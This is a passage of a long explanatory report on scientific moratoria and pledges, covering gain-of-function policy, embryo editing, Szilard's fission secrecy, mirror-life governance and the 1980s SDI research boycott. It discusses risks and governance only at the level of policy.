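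The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that grants proposing to make viruses more dangerous would instead go through an extra layer of review. The government had moved from stopping a whole class of experiments to judging them one by one, much as it had with recombinant DNA.

The Covid-19 pandemic made the question political because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt. The NIH carried out the order in a notice, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. The agency ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for all other such research until a new policy was ready. In September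 the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for the new restrictions had already passed.

The new policy came on July 20, 2026. In the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research counts as dangerous if it meets two tests. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

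- making a germ's effects more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated germ

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

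Before applying for federal money, a researcher must declare in writing whether a project meets, or might meet, this definition. Research that meets it gets no federal money. If a project only might meet it, a committee at the researcher's institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single national body reviews the plan to make sure no banned research takes place. That body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. If funded work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

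After a breach, both the scientist and the institution can lose their current federal funding and their eligibility for new funding for up to five years. This penalty is far harsher than the restriction on Charles Thomas's grant at Harvard, and it gives universities a strong reason to monitor their staff. The policy also allows audits, which could correct the NIH's long-standing dependence on rumors and reporters to detect breaches, but it doesn't require them.

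Federal restrictions largely do not cover private laboratories. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation, and it only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures. Its main way of influencing them is to warn that failure to do so may count against them if they ever apply for federal money. Universities that receive federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, so the government at least knows that it exists.

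Critics object mostly to the breadth of the definition. Studying how a bacterium becomes resistant to a drug, for example, can meet the third outcome on the list, and whether it is banned then depends on how a reviewer reads the phrase about societal consequences. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a leader of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease.

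Some evidence supports this complaint. The 2025 order halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Officials also stopped some work on antibodies. Neither kind of research resembles making bird flu airborne. Such rules had affected vaccine researchers earlier. *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses* (Ping, 2015), a study of how to grow flu vaccine more efficiently, explicitly states that the researchers finished every experiment before the 2014 pause.

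The suspension has also lasted much longer than planned. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency wrote detailed rules, which were due in mid-November. Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes for its researchers still showed those projects as paused later that month, about a year and a half after the order.

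Virologists have not produced a new pledge of their own. In 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. They agreed to oppose mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has yet made, but reached no consensus on dangerous pathogens. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a fierce critic of gain-of-function research, complains about this lack of consensus in *Spineless. Again*. His explanation is that the NIH had already chilled debate by siding with the flu experiments. A simpler one is that many virologists' careers and grants depend on work with dangerous germs.

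### Editing an embryo and starting a pregnancy

Most gene editing in medicine changes cells that patients do not pass on to their children. Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment that US regulators approved in 2023, works this way. Editing an embryo can change every cell of the future person, including eggs or sperm, so that person's descendants could inherit a mistake.

Calls for a halt nearly always concern starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Scientists in many countries may edit embryos in the laboratory if they do not implant them, and the technique keeps improving. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in June 2026 on researchers who had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Halting only pregnancies avoids a fault of the 1976 DNA rules, which delayed experiments on the risks they addressed. However,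 each laboratory advance also makes it more tempting to implant an edited embryo.

The organizers of an international summit in Washington set out the norm in December 2015, writing that clinical use of embryo editing would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. They supported continued laboratory research. No one signed a pledge, and the organizers had no power to punish anyone.

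### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing it on by washing his sperm, so the editing exposed the twins to unnecessary risks. A third child from the same project was born later.

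Several American scientists knew what He Jiankui was planning. Some advised him against it, and a Nobel laureate who learned of the pregnancy months before the public did objected in private. None of them went public. They had no obvious body to report to, and a scientist told of a colleague's plans in confidence may hope that advice will be enough. As in the San Francisco and Cline cases, a reporter exposed the work, this time after finding the trial in a Chinese registry.

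A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) recounts. The court also fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. His university had already dismissed him. His penalty was much heavier than any in the recombinant DNA cases, but it came from a criminal court applying a law on medical practice, not from the scientists whose norm he had broken. China later made implanting an edited embryo a separate crime.

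The norm survived in the sense that leading scientists condemned the experiment and nobody else has publicly claimed such a birth. The lack of other claims is weaker evidence than it seems, because a clinic that edited embryos would have good reason to keep the birth secret, and the child would look like any other.

### Proposals for a halt with an end date

In March 2019 a group of scientists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos to make genetically modified children, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing*. The group also wanted an international framework to govern the technology. It asked governments, not scientists, to make the promise. Each country would voluntarily rule out clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. It could then permit a particular use if it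 first gave public notice, assessed the case openly and found broad support among its own people.

Five years passed without governments taking up the plan. At the next international summit, in London in 2023, the organizers concluded that scientists had not shown embryo editing to be safe and that the public debate was unfinished. In May 2025 the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international halt. Undark quotes their estimate that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade".

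The three organizations gave up little by making the call, because their members mostly develop treatments for people who are already born and had no plans to edit embryos for pregnancy. They also had an interest in making it, since a scandal over damaged babies could turn the public against those treatments too, but that interest does not make their estimate wrong.

### Companies approach the line

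The people with such plans are now in private companies. In August 2025, NPR (2025) reported on Manhattan Genomics, the first company to announce publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Cathy Tie, one of its founders, promised to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie then started Origin Genomics in New York. In *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, Stein (2026) reported in September that Origin hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Another company, Bootstrap Bio, has also shut down, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Investors in a fourth, Preventive, include the cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong.

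None of these companies is known to have broken the norm by starting a pregnancy. They could not legally do so in the United States. For about a decade, Congress has added a rider of roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills, barring the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Ben Hurlbut, a scholar of science and technology at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line". But it lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it, and Manhattan Genomics was campaigning to change it before the company closed.

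The US government cannot use grants to control this work as it did with recombinant DNA, because another federal provision bans government funding of research on human embryos and these companies therefore have no NIH money to lose. Patents give some control instead. The Broad Institute, a research center that licenses important editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them to make heritable changes in people. Patents give little control in countries where their owner has no rights or cannot enforce them.

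Companies could move embryo editing abroad. Preventive has considered experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Undark cites. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, California, the biologist Max Berry, who co-founded Nucleostream, suggested implanting edited embryos in another country. Origin Genomics has said that it will work only in the United States.

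### What a halt costs families

Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, argues that it is better to correct a gene before birth because treating an adult usually cannot reverse the damage a genetic disease has already done. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, quotes him as saying that embryo editing could become one of the most important health technologies of the century if it proves safe. Harrington has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while gene therapy for a patient often costs millions. If he is right, a long halt would leave some children with diseases that doctors could have prevented.

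There are few such children, however, because most couples at risk can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing offers something new mainly to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. At that rate, a ten-year halt would affect fewer than 120 American births. The need is greater elsewhere. A 2020 report by the US national academies and Britain's Royal Society estimated that up to 200 couples in India might be in this position because of the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease.

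Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with these couples but could imagine extending the treatment to women who produce only a few embryos. Berry went much further, telling the Berkeley audience that there was not "really any benefit" in using embryo editing against disease and that its real purpose was enhancement, such as taller or smarter children. His view undercuts the argument that a halt mainly harms sick families, at least as a description of what some supporters want.

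The safety problem is also hard to solve by testing. An editing tool may change some cells of an embryo and miss others, or change different cells in different ways. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so a good result does not guarantee that the rest are healthy. Newer tools make fewer mistakes, but a clinic still cannot check the cells it leaves in the embryo. In one recent study of non-reproductive cells, researchers cut unwanted insertions and deletions to fewer than one in 500 edits.

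### Who decides that the conditions are met

Some opponents of a moratorium object more to conditions that nobody can apply than to waiting. For example, the organizers of the 2015 summit called for "broad agreement in society" but did not say who would measure it or how much support would be enough. Anyone can therefore claim that the condition has already been met, or keep claiming indefinitely that it hasn't. He Jiankui was encouraged by a 2017 report in which the US national academies said that trials might be permissible under strict conditions. His project did not meet those conditions, but no one was responsible for telling him so before he acted.

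It would be easy to claim public consent on the basis of opinion polls. Berry and Armstrong have both cited polling by the Pew Research Center. Berry cited a 2020 survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. But in the same survey, majorities in 16 countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

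Preventive has promised to publish all its findings and to avoid clinical trials until the technology is proven safe, according to Business Standard (2025). Preventive itself would decide whether that condition had been met, and outsiders cannot tell what it would accept as proof. The flu researchers of 2012 likewise declared their own conditions met.

A fixed term removes this loophole while it lasts, but its length is partly a guess. Berry thought that, with enough money, someone could implant an edited embryo within 12 to 24 months. Amato said in 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients, and the three organizations behind the ten-year call expected the research to take far longer than a decade. If each group may act on its own estimate, the unilateralist's curse applies. The 2019 proposal dealt with this better than the others because it followed a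 fixed term with a public decision by a government.

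## Agreements made before the danger exists: nuclear fission and mirror life

Flu researchers and scientists who edit embryos argued about experiments that were already possible. Researchers have also tried to agree on limits before anyone could do the harmful thing. In 1939, six years before the first atomic bomb, some physicists tried to keep results on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, out of print. Biologists are now trying to stop anyone from making mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

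### Szilard's request

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying in 1933 about chain reactions, in which particles from one atom set off changes in the next. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were unimpressed, and the reactions he had in mind at the time would not have worked. Szilard predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late" (quoted in Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

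News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction in uranium was possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi, who doubted that a chain reaction would happen, thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen.

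On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had written that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. By Weart's account, the letter was more tentative and mainly explained what a later cable would be about if the New York physicists agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

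The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, but Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay publication. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a specific plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

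Support came quickly. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Szilard's friends brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts. The plan mainly lacked the consent of the French.

### Why the French published

Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and his group thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They expected nuclear power much sooner, and feared they would struggle to fund it if others published first. They also found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

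An American news service made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already made the French discovery. The group had found a different and harmless kind of neutron, but the French concluded that the secret was out. They cabled that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late", and soon afterward that they would publish.

On April 22, *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. The Columbia group gave up and released its own papers.

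### The journal review system of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked a government committee to act, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young physicists who held back papers, because their careers depended on publishing.

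For a while Szilard tried to hold back publications one paper at a time. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting the element that became plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made carbon suitable for a reactor. George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually got Fermi to agree. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a paper on the first step toward plutonium by two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

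Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then turned these favors into a system. He asked journal editors, through a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, to send him papers on fission before printing them. The committee released the harmless papers and showed the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the plan covered American fission research, although no law required it and the government had no role in it.

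Both the 1939 plan and Breit's promised to protect priority, so the war better explains why only Breit's succeeded. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed the consent of only a few editors, and he wrote to them as a member of a committee of the Academy, while Szilard had no job in 1939.

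The silence probably did some good, because German scientists had measured carbon wrongly and could have corrected the error if they had seen Fermi's figure. Instead, they abandoned carbon and tried to use a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

The halt in publishing fission research also revealed information, because a specialist who read the journals was likely to notice the sudden gap. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that papers on fission had disappeared. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so his letter was not Moscow's only warning.

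Breit's system restricted who could read the research but not who could do it. American physicists continued their work, and Turner's idea led to the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The system therefore succeeded in keeping knowledge from an enemy but did nothing to reduce the general danger of nuclear weapons. The current proposals on mirror life are closer to the reverse, since they would stop some of the work and keep the rest public.

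### Why a mirror bacterium might be dangerous

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things almost always build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. A molecule that binds to one form often can't bind to the other because their shapes don't fit. A bacterium made entirely of reversed molecules could work normally on its own, but other organisms' molecules often could not bind to it.

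*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) explained how mirror bacteria could evade immune defenses. An immune system recognizes bacteria by molecules of a particular handedness, and cuts up their proteins to trigger antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the body clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply inside people, animals and possibly plants.

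Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food, because many nutrients have the wrong handedness. However, common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and biologists could engineer a mirror strain to use ordinary glucose.

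Some of the people who issued this warning had wanted to make such bacteria. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest daring projects to the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. The foundation then awarded $4 million for work toward mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). John Glass, a biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who attended, later pointed out that the meeting had included no immunologist.

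*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how researchers came to see mirror life as dangerous. Kevin Esvelt of MIT took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning, and none could. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, joined the effort to disprove the danger and came to believe it was real.

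### What the scientists asked for

Adamala and 37 co-authors made these recommendations in *Science*:

- Nobody should create a mirror organism, even a weakened one, unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.
- Authorities should not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders should say that they will not pay for it.
- Governance should also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.
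- Governments and others should consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components, and passing further laws.

The scientists who proposed the halt wanted no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine. They also encouraged studies of how the immune system responds to such molecules, so that the halt would not block research into whether it was justified. The 1976 DNA rules had partly blocked research into whether they were justified.

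Weakened bacteria were the main technical safeguard at Asilomar, but Adamala and colleagues rejected that approach for mirror bacteria. They argued that evolution or human error could defeat the safeguards, and that once one laboratory had made a weakened mirror bacterium, another could fairly easily engineer a robust one. They did not say who would judge the "compelling evidence" that their exception requires.

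### Commitments since 2024

Adamala said in 2025 that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to make them, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris that June, and many felt that self-regulation was not enough. More meetings followed in Manchester and at the US National Academies. The table lists the main public steps, most of which Ireland and Ornes report.

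| Date | Body | Step | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Participants at the anniversary conference at Asilomar | Signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk | The signers, morally |
| October 2025 | UK Research and Innovation, a public funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse | Nobody outright; the guidance is not a refusal to fund |
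| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy | Refused to fund research toward mirror organisms | Those it funds |
| By February 2026 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
| March 2026 | UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Warned of a possible catastrophic threat to humanity | Nobody |
| By April 2026 | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Refused to finance research leading to a mirror microorganism | Those it funds |

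The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition, but it announced no rule. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had declared an immediate moratorium. He thought it was "a simple ask" that scientists not do research specifically aimed at creating mirror life.

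The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convened the *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which includes scientists at Chinese institutions and is preparing recommendations for governments. Their inclusion matters because Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organization, conclude in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. They also reject secrecy as unworkable and destabilizing, since the materials and skills are available around the world.

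There seems to be time to negotiate. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, from November 2026, estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to 30 years. This estimate is not independent of the earlier warnings. Ireland gave the same range in February, citing the technical report behind the *Science* paper, and Matthew Nicotra is an author of both that paper and the guide.

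### Doubts about the risk

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes him saying that such a bacterium "isn't going to survive well". He later told Ornes that mirror life was about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity. Adamala and colleagues accept that finding food would be harder, but argue that freedom from predators could make up for it. Calculation can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on which bacterium someone copied and where it ended up.

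Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, points out in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (*Nature*, 2025) that bacteria also contain complex sugars called glycans. Their handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh who co-wrote the *Science* paper, was also skeptical at first. He reasoned that the body can make antibodies against any shape, so it should be able to handle a mirror shape. He changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps of the immune response. The cells that first detect an invader use handed receptors, and without a signal from those cells, the later defenses may not start. His reply does not fully answer the point about glycans, which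 immune cells might still recognize.

Fady thinks this should be checked next, and that a laboratory could do so without making anything close to a living mirror cell. So far, computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, while the evidence that immune systems would fail to detect them comes from experiments with single molecules. This evidence is enough to justify not building a mirror cell, since anyone would gain so little from it, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe would be.

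### Whole organisms or ribosomes

Most of the remaining dispute is about the steps before a whole mirror organism, especially building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Chemists can already make mirror proteins, but slowly. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest made at the time he wrote. A working mirror ribosome could produce many shorter mirror proteins quickly. Drug developers are interested in such molecules because they last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response.

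Adamala would stop at the ribosome. She told Ornes that the path from there to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu says the gap is enormous. He has worked on a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, is still years from finishing it, and expects it to make proteins of no more than about 300 amino acids. A cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components, and nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living cells.

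The *Science* paper leaves this question open. Its list of components to prevent includes a complete set of proteins but does not mention ribosomes. Fady would rather nobody made them, but could accept their use outside cells if nobody ever put one into a living organism or synthetic cell. His condition keeps the medical benefit, but it would be hard to enforce, since a laboratory with a working ribosome could put it into a cell in private.

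The choice also affects how much a halt would sacrifice. Supporters of a ban on mirror bacteria argue that it would sacrifice little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. A mirror ribosome could be one of the best ways to make them. If the ban covers ribosomes too, medicine has to rely on slower chemical methods, which weakens the supporters' argument.

Zhu proposes waiting instead for a checkpoint, the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He argues that a mirror version would still be much harder to build, so governments would have time to act with better knowledge. Another advantage is that everyone would probably hear when the checkpoint was reached. But Kalra and colleagues think waiting for warning signs offers little protection, because there are few reliable ones and laws and treaties take a long time. Governments could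 meet both concerns by agreeing on the rules now and having the strictest take effect at the checkpoint.

Zhu has an obvious interest in keeping ribosome research legal, and Zhu's opponents have backers too. According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, public agencies paid for much of the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have supported much of the recent campaign against mirror life. Neither Zhu's interest nor the campaign's funding is evidence of how hard it is to get from a ribosome to a cell.

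### Is early agreement easier?

The usual argument for acting early is that few careers and little money yet depend on the work. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar meeting agreed on mirror life but not on dangerous pathogens, which seems to support this argument. Wain-Hobson, who calls mirror life "an easy target", offers a different explanation: leading researchers had already set out the dangers of mirror life in *Science*, and senior NIH officials had not taken a side on it beforehand, whereas they had on flu.

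The dispute over mirror ribosomes also fits the argument about careers and money. Scientists agree most readily about the whole mirror organism, which almost nobody is trying to make, and disagree about the ribosome, which a laboratory has spent a decade on and drug developers could use. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, as saying that "we should not restrict research too early".

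People give up less when they agree to restraint early, but the danger is also harder to believe in then. The fission agreement failed in the spring of 1939, even though very few laboratories could do the important experiments and there was no nuclear industry to protect. The prospect of money was still enough to worry the French, and secrecy looked unnecessary because the danger was distant. The agreement succeeded a year later, when more people were working on fission and more depended on it.

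Campaigners against mirror life have dealt with this second problem better than Szilard could. They had a 299-page technical report and eminent signers, some of whom were giving up their own plans. They also had an easier case, because mirror bacteria seem to have few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment adds that nuclear weapons already existed when experts raised the alarm, but Szilard had raised it before they were built. The lack of benefits probably explains more of the agreement on mirror life than the early warning does.

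Nobody has yet had a real chance to break that agreement. A norm against creating babies from edited embryos also existed before anyone had done it, and He Jiankui ignored it. However, a mirror bacterium would be much harder to make without backers. James Smith, who leads the fund that organizes many of the discussions on mirror life, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at roughly $500 million to $1 billion. At that price, funders could stop most scientists by refusing to pay, but they could not stop a government that wanted a weapon. Ireland's July 2026 article *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported the UN board's warning that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would allow more people to attempt it.

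## Pledges by weapons scientists and AI researchers

Governments need scientists to build weapons, and scientists have sometimes pledged not to help. In 1985 and 1986, several thousand American academics pledged not to accept money for missile defense research. AI researchers have signed pledges and open letters about weapons, biology and the pace of their own field, and a few have resigned. A professor usually gives up less by refusing than a company employee does, because the professor can apply for another grant, while the employee may have to give up the job.

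### The missile-defense boycott

In 1983 President Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program that critics called Star Wars, followed. In the spring of 1985 SDI officials set out to recruit university scientists. That June Lisbeth Gronlund, a physics graduate student at Cornell University, and her colleague David Wright began asking faculty there to refuse SDI funding, according to the magazine Physics Today. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a petition at the University of Illinois, and the two campaigns agreed on a common text.

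Thomsen's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018) reproduces that text in full. Signers pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. They argued that no defense could reliably protect the American population, that a partial one would speed up the arms race, and that officials might classify the results of open university research. They also warned that scientists who opposed the program but took its money would help it politically. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, similarly told Physics Today that Congress would see every application for funds as a scientific endorsement.

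The pledge spread department by department. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985. A newspaper story, *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, reported signatures from 42 of 56 physicists and 25 of 42 mathematicians, apparently at Princeton. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that the pledge had spread to more than 40 campuses, and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them.

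By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, and the pledge had majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Fifty-seven percent of the faculty in the country's 20 top-ranked physics departments had signed. The total later reached nearly 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates, according to Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. A British version did about as well in the departments it reached, where Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reported 545 signatures from 1,051 scientists.

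### Whether the program lacked researchers

SDI does not seem to have run short of applicants. In the first months of 1986, its university division received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and had enough money for only 10 percent of them, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). If the proposals were of similar size, 2,700 of the applicants could have withdrawn without leaving any of the money unspent. Gronlund conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

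Support for the pledge was also strongest among people whose work the program didn't need. James Ionson, SDI's chief scientist, said that most signers worked in fields unrelated to SDI. Another official, Simon Worden, told Physics Today that very little SDI research was basic and that only a small percentage of engineers and technical staff had signed. Both men had an interest in belittling the boycott, but an estimate from Cornell partly supports them. The head of electrical engineering there estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, especially faculty members who worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams.

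These figures count applicants and are little evidence of their quality. Most of the faculty at the best physics departments refused, so SDI may have had to choose from a weaker pool. The officials would have been unlikely to publicize that, and nobody seems to have measured it.

Federal grant records made it possible to check this pledge without an inspector. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Physics Today mentioned a signer who had taken SDI funds. For many signers, though, keeping the pledge took no effort. A mathematician who would never have applied for SDI funds, for example, gave up nothing by refusing them.

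Signing the pledge may have been riskier than complying with it. At his confirmation hearing, Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told senators he was "not particularly interested" in department money going to outspoken opponents of its aims, even for basic research. Robert Park of the American Physical Society put the Pentagon's share of federal research and development at 73 percent, so a physicist with other military grants had some reason to worry about losing them.

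The organizers had always wanted to influence Congress more than to deprive the program of staff. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, treats it as a social movement in which scientists crossed the boundary between science and politics. Kogut, who as an organizer was not the best judge, wrote that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. The public was harder to convince. In CBS News/New York Times polling, 62 percent of Americans thought such a defense could work in January 1985, and 58 percent still did in November.

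The Union of Concerned Scientists commissioned a poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists that helps explain what the signers objected to. The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent, but they favored basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent. Many signers probably refused money for experiments they considered harmless, because they did not want to endorse the experiments' purpose. The signers of the recombinant DNA moratorium, by contrast, thought the experiments themselves might be dangerous.

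Jack Ruina, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, shared the signers' doubts about SDI but disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research and about pressuring colleagues. Some campaigners at Cornell originally wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but dropped the idea. A pledge formally restricts only those who sign it, but colleagues may still feel pressure when three quarters of the department has signed. According to Physics Today, the organizers evidently wanted to apply such pressure.

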